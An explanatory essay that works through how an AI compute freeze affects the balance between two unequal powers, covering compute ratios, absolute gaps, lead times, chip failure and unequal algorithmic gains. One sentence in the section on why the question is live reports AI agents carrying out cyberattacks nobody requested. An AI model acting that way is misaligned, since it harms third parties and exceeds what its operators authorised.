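# Ratios, absolute gaps and thresholds: what an AI compute freeze does to two unequal powers as algorithms improve

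## What a compute freeze holds fixed and what keeps growing

A compute freeze is an agreement to cap some measure of AI development, usually computing hardware, at a stated level. Advanced AI systems need enormous amounts of hardware, and inspectors can count chips. Software is harder to limit. Researchers keep finding ways to get more capable models out of the same machines, and a cap on chips does not stop them. If two rival powers enter a freeze with unequal amounts of hardware and both keep improving their software, the effect on the balance between them is not obvious.

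### Chips, training runs and algorithms

Compute is the calculation that goes into building and running AI. Its unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as multiplying two numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second at its peak. Training a model on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, took roughly 10²⁵ operations. At peak speed, one H100 would need about 160 years to do this, and 10,000 of them would need about six days. In practice, it would take several times longer because chips rarely run near their peak.

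A side's compute stock is the AI chips it holds, counted in units of one standard chip. Most public estimates use the H100 as the standard. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. The peak rate of Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

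The same chips are used for training, the long calculation that produces a model, and for inference, which is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running one copy takes a few. Serving many customers takes many copies, though. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, divided roughly evenly between inference and research and training combined.

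Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that lets the same computation produce a more capable model. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta had used about 30.8 million, on more powerful chips, to train the largest version of Llama 3.1. DeepSeek needed fewer chip-hours because of better design, including an architecture that uses only part of the model to process each word.

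Researchers express such savings as a compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 2 means that a new method reaches the same result with half the compute. The efficiency multiplier is the product of all the gains since a chosen base date, and effective compute is physical compute times that multiplier. If a laboratory has 10 chips and its methods have become three times as efficient since January, it has as much effective compute as it would have had with 30 chips in January.

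### Three things a freeze could fix

The simplest freeze fixes the number of chips each side owns. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so this freeze would be a sharp change. Algorithms would keep improving, however, and an owner could still complete a very large training run by running its existing chips for longer.

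A second kind of freeze caps the size of a training run. Barnett analyses one in which states prohibit training above a compute threshold, gather large clusters of chips into monitored data centres and let each other verify compliance. Chip stocks could keep growing under such a rule. A side with more chips could not exceed the threshold in any one run, but it could train more models, run more experiments and serve more users. As methods improve, a run of the permitted size yields a more capable model, and Barnett concludes that governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

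The remaining option is to fix capability itself by barring any model that exceeds a stated level of performance, however little compute it took. Each year, algorithmic progress would then reduce the number of chips needed to reach that level. A capability limit comes closest to what people who worry about dangerous AI want to control, but someone has to measure capability, preferably before the model exists. Barnett points out that a state could delete a dangerous model and still be unable to prove to its rivals that no copy survived.

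Any limit on chips also needs a rule for the chips already in place. Grandfathering lets each owner keep and use them, which preserves the ratio between the two sides on the day of the freeze. If one side holds 10 units that day and the other holds 1, the ratio stays at 10 to 1. Grandfathering also gives both sides a reason to buy as much as they can beforehand. Barnett expects that states might stockpile compute if they see a global prohibition coming.

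### How unequal the real stocks are

The commonly cited ratio of US to Chinese AI compute is about ten to one. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, put it between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 in April 2026. They weight each country's stock of AI processors by the effectiveness of each processor, and they acknowledge that the Chinese total is very uncertain. An analyst has to estimate the installed base, the output of Chinese factories, legal imports, smuggling and the working life of the chips. For Huawei's 2025 production of AI chips alone, the Trump administration estimated 200,000, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000.

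Epoch AI's figures, which run to the end of 2025, allow a rough cross-check. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total near 20 million. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of that total, or about 14 million. For China, the best available basis is an estimate of smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of roughly 2 million.

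The table divides one set of figures by the other. It holds China's legally acquired and domestically made chips at about 1.3 million and varies only the number of smuggled chips.

| Smuggled to China | Chinese total | Five US companies, relative to China | Everyone outside China, relative to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.6 million | 9 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| 660,000 | 2.0 million | 7 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
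| 1.6 million | 2.9 million | 5 to 1 | 6 to 1 |

The American figure should lie between the last two columns, because other US firms and firms in third countries also own chips. That puts the middle case between 7 and 9, a little below Phillips-Robins and Tan's range. Ten to one is a fair round number, though it perhaps slightly overstates the American lead. Given the uncertainty about smuggling alone, the true ratio could be as low as five or six to one.

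Other methods are no more certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* works backwards from demand, which requires guessing what share of China's chips is operating at a given moment. Its guess is 20%, with a range of 10% to 30%. Each percentage point changes the estimate by about 186,000 H100-equivalents, so this assumption alone can shift the total by millions.

The counts leave out memory speed and rented chips. They compare chips by peak arithmetic performance, so Nvidia's H200 counts as exactly one H100, although its memory is considerably faster. They also omit the computing power that Chinese companies rent from foreign cloud providers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The top of that range is more than four times what China appears to own. It is an outer bound and probably far too high,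 but a freeze that counted only owned chips would attribute all rented capacity to the owners rather than the users.

### How fast the algorithms improve

The estimates here are even further apart. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Over three years, that compounds to a factor of 27 at the low end and 216,000 at the high end. The low end is close to an older Epoch AI estimate, cited on the wiki page *Compute & Hardware*, that the efficiency of language models doubles every 8 months, or grows 2.8 times a year. The stated interval for the doubling time is 5 to 14 months, which means growth of between 1.8 and 5.3 times a year.

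Much of the spread probably comes from researchers measuring different things. Josephson's team held the data fixed and measured how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Their estimate therefore leaves out gains from better data, from the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, and from techniques that let a finished model reason for longer before it answers. An estimate based on what the finished product can do includes all of these gains, so it should be higher.

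Scale matters too. On a very small model, Josephson's team combined three techniques that help at any size and got a gain of about 3.5. For the transformer, the design behind modern language models, they put the gain at 10 to 50 when the model is large, with little benefit when it is small. Two honest measurements of the same innovation can therefore disagree by a factor of ten. (Whether two unequal powers would then receive the same gain is a separate problem.)

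Progress is also uneven. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that AI companies typically find many improvements of around 1.2 times, some of 2 times, and occasionally one of 10 times. Progress will look very fast over a short period that happens to include one of the big improvements.

The running example assumes a constant threefold gain each year, the bottom of Barnett's range. Neither the rate nor its constancy is a forecast. A freeze might slow algorithmic progress, because the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Josephson expects hardware limits to slow progress without halting it.

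### Why the question is live

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gives two reasons for AI companies to slow down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is that, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei proposes three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, taking into account how hard compliance is to verify.

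Pacing is milder than a freeze. Amodei writes that it does not mean halting training or technical progress, and he hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. But he also argues that the United States could keep its lead through a coordinated slowdown, and that claim depends on how one measures a lead.

In the same month, the two governments held a first dialogue on AI as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Then, at a summit in Washington, they agreed to a standing dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. The next exchange was due by November.

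The leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen produced little. ChinaTechNews's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that, before the meeting, Bessent said the dialogue would cover testing advanced models before release, but it carried no commitment to slow development. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that, after the meeting on 19 November, President Trump said both leaders favoured minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Bessent added that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says President Xi urged closer coordination on safety risks and on keeping AI under human control. It does not mention a separate session of the dialogue.

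The two countries still competed over hardware. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. So far they have agreed to nothing that would limit either country's chips, training runs or capabilities.

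### Ten units against one

Suppose a freeze fixes the number of AI chips two powers have, leaving one with 10 units of compute and the other with 1. Each year, algorithmic progress triples what a unit of compute can achieve, and both sides get the full benefit. On the day of the freeze, the compute ratio is 10 and the absolute gap, the larger side's effective compute minus the smaller side's, is 9.

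A year later neither side has added a chip. The larger side has an effective compute of 30 and the smaller side has 3, so the ratio is still 10 and the gap is now 27. An official on the larger side could report that the freeze has preserved the balance exactly, while an official on the smaller side could report that their country is three times as far behind. Both calculations are correct, so the arithmetic alone doesn't settle which official is right about the balance of power.

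## How to calculate the ratio, the absolute gap and the lead in time

The two officials are looking at different quantities that can be related algebraically. The larger side has a compute stock of C₁ and the smaller side has C₂, and the freeze holds both constant. The efficiency multiplier after t years, A(t), is the same for both sides and equals 1 on the day of the freeze. The larger side's effective compute is then A(t) × C₁, and the smaller side's is A(t) × C₂.

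Divide one by the other and A(t) cancels, which leaves C₁/C₂. The compute ratio doesn't move, however fast algorithms improve. Subtract one from the other and A(t) stays. The absolute gap is A(t) × (C₁ − C₂), so it grows exactly as fast as the multiplier. In the running example, the multiplier triples each year:

| Years since the freeze | Efficiency multiplier | Larger side | Smaller side | Ratio | Absolute gap |
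|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 1 | 3 | 30 | 3 | 10 | 27 |
| 2 | 9 | 90 | 9 | 10 | 81 |
| 3 | 27 | 270 | 27 | 10 | 243 |

Progress doesn't have to be steady for this to hold. If the multiplier jumps tenfold one year and stalls the next, the gap does the same, and the ratio is still 10. But both sides must have the same multiplier. If one has better methods, A(t) no longer cancels out of the ratio.

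### The lead in years

After two years the smaller side has 9 units of effective compute. Shortly afterwards it reaches 10, which is what the larger side had on the day of the freeze. That delay is the lead time. If efficiency grows by a constant factor g each year, the smaller side draws level with the larger side's starting position after L years, where g^L × C₂ = C₁. Taking logarithms gives

L = ln(C₁/C₂) / ln(g).

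With a ratio of 10 and threefold annual growth, the lead in time is ln 10 divided by ln 3, or 2.303 / 1.099, which is about 2.1 years. The lead is the same whatever the starting date. For example, if the larger side starts with 10 units and the smaller with 1, the larger side has 30 units after one year, and the smaller side reaches 30 about 2.1 years later.

Faster shared progress widens the absolute gap but shortens the lead in time, because we multiply by the growth factor to calculate the gap and divide by its logarithm to calculate the lead.

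| Yearly multiplier | Gap after one year | Gap after three years | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 72 | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 27 | 243 | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 90 | 9,000 | 1 year |
| 60 | 540 | 1.9 million | 6.7 months |

Each of these rates has been seriously proposed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a gain of roughly 2 to 6 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, counting all stages of training. The sixtyfold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk. MIRI identified the models that had reached each level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model, fitted a line for each level, and averaged the slopes, using judgement to set the weights. *A Rosetta Stone for AI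 Benchmarks* (2025) tried a similar direct calculation and got a median of about 10, but individual estimates ran from 2 to 400, and it called the method "quite unreliable". Epoch AI's interval alone allows a lead of between seven months and 3.3 years.

Uncertainty about the chip count affects the estimated lead much less. At threefold growth, halving the ratio from 10 to 5 shortens the lead by only about seven and a half months, and raising it to 12 adds two months. An analyst who wants a better estimate of the lead should probably work on the rate of algorithmic progress before recounting smuggled chips.

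These leads apply only under a freeze, when the smaller side can catch up through better algorithms but not through more chips. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) breaks recent yearly growth in effective compute into factors of 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from investment and 3 from algorithms, which multiply to about 11. If both sides grew at that rate, a tenfold ratio would be a lead of just under a year. A freeze removes the hardware and investment factors, so the same ratio becomes a lead of 2.1 years. The absolute gap also grows more slowly, reaching 27 after a year instead of about 101. The larger side's official could welcome both effects, though the freeze doesn't change the ratio.

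The formula also assumes that the yearly rate stays constant. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses an investigation of Anthropic in which the evaluator METR found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Cotra treats effective compute as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", and reasons that the multipliers must have been growing perhaps two to three times as fast as before. At the low end of that range, threefold yearly growth would become ninefold, and the lead would halve to just over a year. If the freeze slowed algorithmic progress to 1.5 times a year, the lead would be 5.7 years. With no progress at all, the gap stays at 9 and the smaller side never reaches 10.

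### Which unit to use

The gap of 243 is in base-date units, which are defined by the methods available on the day of the freeze. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy, uses the same convention.

An equally legitimate unit is one unit of compute running each year's best methods. In that unit, the larger side has 10 every year, the smaller side has 1 and the gap is 9. Dividing a figure in base-date units by A(t) converts it to this unit. The official who says that the balance is unchanged could therefore point to a constant gap as well as a constant ratio.

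The right unit depends on what the compute is for. Base-date units are right for a fixed task, such as searching satellite images for missile launchers. Suppose both sides use AI for this search, and at the base date one unit of compute can check one batch of images a day. Three years later, the larger side can check 270 batches a day and the smaller side 27. The launchers are no harder to spot than before, so a gap of 243 base-date units means the larger side can check 243 more batches a day.

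Now suppose one side uses AI to look for flaws in the other's computer networks, while the other uses AI to find and patch them first. Three times as much effective compute doesn't make the attacker three times as dangerous if the defender's has tripled too. Each side needs to know how much effective compute it has against an opponent who uses current methods. Today's units are the better choice here because they still give 10 against 1. Many real contests are a mixture, because the opponent's new software gets harder to attack every year but the old software in a power station may not.

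### What each side gains from the same improvement

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, examine what happens when actors with unequal resources receive the same efficiency gains. They distinguish two effects of a single improvement. The access effect reduces the investment needed to reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect increases the performance that a given investment buys. On a graph of performance against investment, the access effect moves the curve to the left and the performance effect moves it up.

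In the running example, performance that took 10 units on the day of the freeze takes 3.3 units a year later and 1.1 units a year after that. At 2.1 years it takes 1 unit, so the smaller side can achieve it. By then, the larger side's 10 units can do what 100 would have done at the start. The lead time is how long the access effect takes to bring the smaller side up to an old frontier, and the growing gap in base-date units reflects how far the performance effect has moved the frontier in the meantime. Pilz and colleagues conclude that capabilities can spread to more actors while the largest investors continue to discover new capabilities first.

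Their measure of efficiency starts with dollars. One function converts dollars into operations (the price performance of hardware), and another converts operations into model performance (algorithmic efficiency). Under a freeze on chips, only the second can improve. In their image recognition example, the cost of training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of at least 200. Algorithms halved the compute required every nine months, a factor of 40 over four years. The price performance of chips doubled about every two years, another factor of 4. Multiplied together, these give 160, close to the observed fall. With a fixed stock of chips, only the factor of 40 from algorithms would have remained.

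The basic model assumes that investment stays constant, that everyone has equal access to efficiency improvements, and that each actor can use only the models it trains itself. The first assumption was false when Pilz and colleagues wrote, because AI companies' investment had risen thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest investors, who pulled further ahead as a result. A chip freeze would make the first assumption roughly true but would not affect the second, which Pilz and colleagues also relax. They point out that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. The third assumption would fail if the smaller side bought access to the larger side's models, downloaded published ones or stole them. The 2.1 years would then overstate how long the smaller side has to wait for the capability, though not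 for the compute.

### Why old chips gain from software but not from hardware progress

A better training method can run on chips that a company bought years ago. A better chip design helps only when someone builds and installs the new chip. *GATE* captures this difference in its equation for the stock of effective compute, C:

yearly change in C = C × (growth rate of software efficiency) − C × (depreciation rate) + new investment × hardware efficiency × software efficiency.

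Software progress appears in the first term and raises the whole existing stock, while hardware efficiency appears only in the last term, alongside new investment. A strict freeze sets that last term to zero, so hardware progress no longer affects either power, but software progress continues to raise both powers' stocks.

Replacing broken chips with faster ones brings the last term back. Suppose an agreement counts chips by number and lets owners replace the 10% that fail each year. If the replacements are twice as fast, a stock of 100 old chips becomes 90 old ones plus 10 new ones that do the work of 20, so its total computing power grows by 10%. If only the larger side can get the faster chips, the ratio rises from 10 to 11 in the first year. Counting in units of a standard chip avoids this, because the owner can then replace ten broken chips with only five of the new ones.

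### When one side's chips fail faster

*GATE* puts depreciation at about 30% a year. If both sides lost 30% of their chips annually, the ratio would stay at 10, but effective compute would grow by a factor of 2.1 a year instead of 3, and the lead would lengthen to 3.1 years. That rate is almost certainly too high for a freeze, because it includes chips made obsolete by better ones as well as chips that break down. Epoch AI found that, among five recent chip designs, the median time from release to last use in training a frontier model was 3.9 years. If no better chips were coming, owners would have good reason to keep the old ones running.

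Physical failure is much rarer, but the rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training its model, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about 78% of them from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. People often convert this into an annual failure rate of 9% for the chips. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, objects that Meta was counting interrupted jobs, and that most memory errors clear after a restart. Zeoli instead cites replacement rates from Delta, an American research cluster, of 0.36% a year for Nvidia's A100 chips and 0.82% for its H100s. The H100 rate is based on only two replacements among 608 chips over 146 days, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

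Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, provides a longer record of chip survival. Data cited in Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* show that over 95% of the chips in Titan's best-cooled section survived three years. After six years, survival in that section ranged from above 90% in the coolest positions to just over 60% in the warmest. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020), the study that *GATE* cites for its 30%, also found that reliability depended strongly on how well the chips shed heat. Two sides with identical chips could therefore lose them at different rates because one has better cooling.

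Access to repairs could make a bigger difference. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, and many of the failures required repair by the vendor. At those rates, an owner who could repair nothing would lose 22% to 46% of its machines in a year. That is a pessimistic bound, since local technicians can fix many faults. Even an owner with good support needs spare capacity to cover failures. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) projects that large systems need 5% to 20% more capacity than their work requires.

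China already has part of this problem. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) reports that Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted chips there. Elsewhere, it usually replaces defective chips under a warranty of about three years. Some of the chips in China have been running around the clock for years, and failures have increased. About a dozen small companies now fix them, and one can handle up to 500 a month. If they all could, which is a generous assumption, they would repair 72,000 chips a year. That is roughly a tenth of the median estimate of smuggled chips, so local repairers might just keep up with a failure rate of 10% a year.

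We can assume that the smaller side permanently loses 10% of its compute a year, which is fairly pessimistic, and that the larger side loses 1%. Neither side replaces what it loses, and better algorithms still triple efficiency each year.

| Years since the freeze | Larger side | Smaller side | Ratio | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 1 | 29.7 | 2.7 | 11 | 27.0 |
| 2 | 88.2 | 7.3 | 12.1 | 80.9 |
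| 3 | 262.0 | 19.7 | 13.3 | 242.3 |

The absolute gap is almost the same as it was without any failures, because the smaller side had so little compute to lose. An inspector who tracked only the gap would therefore miss nearly all of the failures' effect. The ratio has risen by a third, and the lead has grown to 2.6 years by year three, because the smaller side's effective compute now grows by a factor of only 2.7 a year and has further to go to reach the larger side's level.

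If the failure rates are swapped, after three years the ratio is down to 7.5 and the gap is 171 instead of 243. With poor maintenance, either side would lose the same fraction of its stock, so the larger side would lose more units.

### Common mistakes

A stock of chips is measured as a rate of work and a training run as an amount of work. A side with 1 unit can complete in ten months the run that a side with 10 units completes in one, as long as it uses its whole stock. *GATE* tracks the two as separate variables for this reason. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also treats them separately in its draft agreement between the United States and China, which prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and has separate provisions for locating and monitoring chips. At the speed that *GATE* assumes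 for an H100, a thousand H100s would reach that limit in 12 days. Both powers could easily do this, so the ratio between their largest permitted runs would be 1 while the ratio between their stocks stayed at 10.

A lead in time can also be shorter than the ratio of national chip stocks suggests. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. At the 11-fold yearly growth in *From AGI to ASI*, six months corresponds to a ratio of about 3.4, well below a chip-stock ratio of 10. The two can differ because national stocks include chips that serve customers and chips owned by companies far from the frontier, so they need not match the compute behind each country's best model. A follower can also learn from what the leader has published.

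Other errors come from mixing units, such as using the fall in prices as the rate of algorithmic progress. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. Using 13 in the formula gives a lead of under 11 months. But prices also fall because chips get cheaper and sellers compete, and neither makes a frozen stock of chips more powerful. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that prices for frontier models fell 5- to 10-fold a year. It then estimates the part due to algorithms by looking only at open models, to limit the effect of competition, and dividing out cheaper hardware. The result is about 3-fold a year, which again gives a lead of 2.1 years.

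Even the measured growth of a chip stock depends on the unit. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6 times over the same year. An analyst who used the first measure for one country and the second for the other would see the ratio between them shift by a factor of almost 1.8, even if their stocks had grown identically. Changing the base date can also hide a real trend. In the running example, the gap in year two is 81 in units of the day of the freeze. If someone then moves the base date to year one without saying so, the gap in year three is also 81.

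A chart with a logarithmic scale can hide the growth of the absolute gap. Each step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by ten, so growth at a constant rate appears as a straight line, and the two sides' effective compute forms two parallel lines. The vertical distance between them represents the ratio, and the horizontal distance is the lead time. Because neither distance changes, a reader may think that the absolute gap is constant too, when it has grown from 9 to 243 in three years. An ordinary scale can mislead in the opposite way. The larger side's line rises steeply while the smaller side's stays near the bottom, so the smaller side seems to be dropping out of the race, although it still has exactly a tenth of its rival's compute.

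## How to check whether both sides receive the same efficiency gain

The smaller side keeps a tenth of its rival's effective compute only while both sides have the same efficiency multiplier. If the larger side's multiplier is A₁ and the smaller side's is A₂, the ratio of their effective compute is

(C₁/C₂) × (A₁/A₂).

A chip freeze fixes the ratio of the two sides' chips but not the ratio of their efficiency. If the larger side's methods are always 50% better than the smaller side's, the ratio of effective compute stays at 15 instead of 10. If the two sides start with equally good methods but the larger side's improve by a factor of 4.5 a year against the smaller side's 3, the ratio is 15 after one year and 34 after three. An inspector who measures both sides' efficiency on a single date can't tell a constant advantage from a growing one.

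### Methods that pay more in larger training runs

Some innovations save the same fraction of compute in every training run, while others save a larger fraction in larger runs. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. Part of the loss cannot be removed because text is partly unpredictable, and the rest shrinks in proportion to C^(−α), where C is training compute and α is the scaling exponent. An innovation that halves the compute needed at every size leaves α unchanged, while one that raises α saves proportionally more compute as runs get larger.

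Suppose a new method raises the exponent α by 20%. Using ten times the compute then divides the reducible loss by 10^(1.2α) instead of 10^α. The old method would need 10^1.2, or about 15.8, times the compute to achieve the same reduction, so a ratio of 10 becomes a ratio of about 16 in base-date units. In general, a ratio r becomes r^(α′/α), where α′ is the new exponent.

Measured in units of the new method, the ratio is still 10, because the smaller side would match its rival if it had ten times as many chips. Under a common multiplier, changing the unit altered only the absolute gap, but here it also alters the ratio. The difference in performance has still widened, because the two sides' reducible losses are proportionally further apart than before.

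Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether real innovations behave this way. They wanted to know which innovations explained an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small transformer, undid one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. All the changes together, including the switch to the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the older design that reads text one word at a time. Even after adding published estimates for improvements the team hadn't tested, the total gain at this scale was less than a factor of 100.

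They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to a large 2023 run of about 1.3 × 10²² operations, they account for a total gain of a factor of 3,360. Two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Switching from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352. Correcting the rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, which had given large runs too little data, contributed a further factor of 3.7.

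For a freeze, the exponents matter more than the totals. Raising the exponent from 0.067 to 0.093 makes a ratio of 10 act like a ratio of 24. But the architectural changes since 2017 that the team tested raised the transformer's exponent only from 0.089 to 0.093, which makes a ratio of 10 act like a ratio of 11. The distortion during a freeze would therefore depend mostly on whether someone invents another design as consequential as the transformer.

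These numbers are uncertain. The largest transformers in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while modern systems have many billions. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The team also left out reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which account for much recent progress, and they note that several earlier studies found little change in exponents between architectures. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments by Josephson's team that give the direction of the result some independent support. The techniques that Josephson's team expected to help only at scale hurt the smaller of two test models and had roughly no net effect on the larger one.

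The effect looks modest when spread over time. Gundlach and colleagues put total progress at perhaps 20-fold at around 10¹⁶ operations and 3,360-fold at the 2023 scale. The two scales are about six factors of ten apart, so the gain was 2.3 times as large for each tenfold increase in compute. Over eleven years, that gives a side with ten times the compute an extra gain of about 8% a year, which would raise the ratio in the running example from 10 to 12.6 in three years. A new architecture, however, would deliver its share all at once.

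The smaller side can also avoid part of the effect, because these gains depend on the size of the training run, not the stock of chips. It could get the same gain, though later, by running its chips for longer. A cap on the size of runs would limit both sides to the same maximum gain.

In the worst case, the smaller side can't use new methods at all. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a deliberately extreme formula in which algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. Capability equals T × A while algorithmic efficiency A is below training compute T, and it stops at T² after that. If A starts at 1 and triples each year in the running example, the smaller side is at its ceiling from the first day and stays at 1. The larger side goes from 10 to 30 to 90 and then stops at 100, so the ratio between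 the two sides rises tenfold.

Scale-dependence also casts doubt on the threefold gain itself. The training compute of notable models has been growing about fourfold a year, and some of what researchers measured as algorithmic progress came from existing algorithms that gave a larger advantage as runs grew. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger transformers with one fixed improvement. The series gains 63% in efficiency every year when measured against LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold. The 63% annual gain would disappear if training runs stopped growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this history as moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress would fail unless compute were limited too. Because a chip freeze does limit compute, the threefold figure probably overstates the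 gain both sides would share.

### Secret methods and copied ones

Even a method that would pay equally on both sides helps only the side that has it. Suppose the smaller side gets every new method τ years late. Its multiplier is then the one its rival had τ years ago, and the ratio becomes

(C₁/C₂) × g^τ,

where g is the yearly gain. At threefold growth, a delay of three months turns a ratio of 10 into 13, seven months into 19, and a full year into 30. A constant delay raises the ratio once and then holds it there. The ratio keeps rising only if the delay keeps lengthening.

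Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how much methods differ between developers. They collected scores for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of exam questions from many subjects. They used a regression to separate the effects of training compute, release period and developer on these scores, then converted each effect into the amount of compute that would have had the same result.

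Between early 2023 and late 2024, progress shared by all developers raised compute efficiency 7.5-fold, or a little over threefold a year. In the regression, the whole gain came between the first and second of its three periods. The largest difference between developers was much greater. Microsoft got 60.5 times as much out of a unit of compute as small developers did, while DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much.

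The 61-fold difference doesn't follow national lines very closely. If it separated the two powers, it would outweigh a tenfold compute ratio. Converting the published coefficients and averaging them on a log scale gives a multiplier of about 7 for three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and 01.AI) and about 14 for seven American ones. Without Microsoft and Nvidia, the American average falls to about 8. Among larger models only, the remaining five American developers lead by a factor of about 3. The margins of error are wide and the data are well over a year old, so this is weak evidence that the American multiplier was somewhat higher at the scale that matters most.

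The study found no reliable efficiency advantage for either side of a compute divide. Developers of smaller models appeared to be more efficient, but the relationship wasn't statistically significant. At the frontier, training compute explained 80% to 90% of performance, so secret methods can explain less of it than the 61-fold figure suggests. After accounting for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile were still 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, so comparing one Chinese model with one American model provides very little evidence about the two countries' multipliers.

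Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines almost exactly the running example, a laboratory with a tenth of its competitors' compute. It starts from the premise that efficiency gains close the gap only if they help the weaker side more. Inventing new methods probably favours the stronger side, because testing whether a method works at scale takes a lot of compute. Google and OpenAI, for example, produced transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Scarcity pushes small laboratories to economise, though, and they lose less when a risky training run fails. Epoch AI doesn't put a number on the stronger side's advantage.

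Each side copies the other, which narrows any lead gained by invention, but copying takes time. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months. Even a laboratory that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run. These delays of seven and three months give the ratios of 19 and 13 above.

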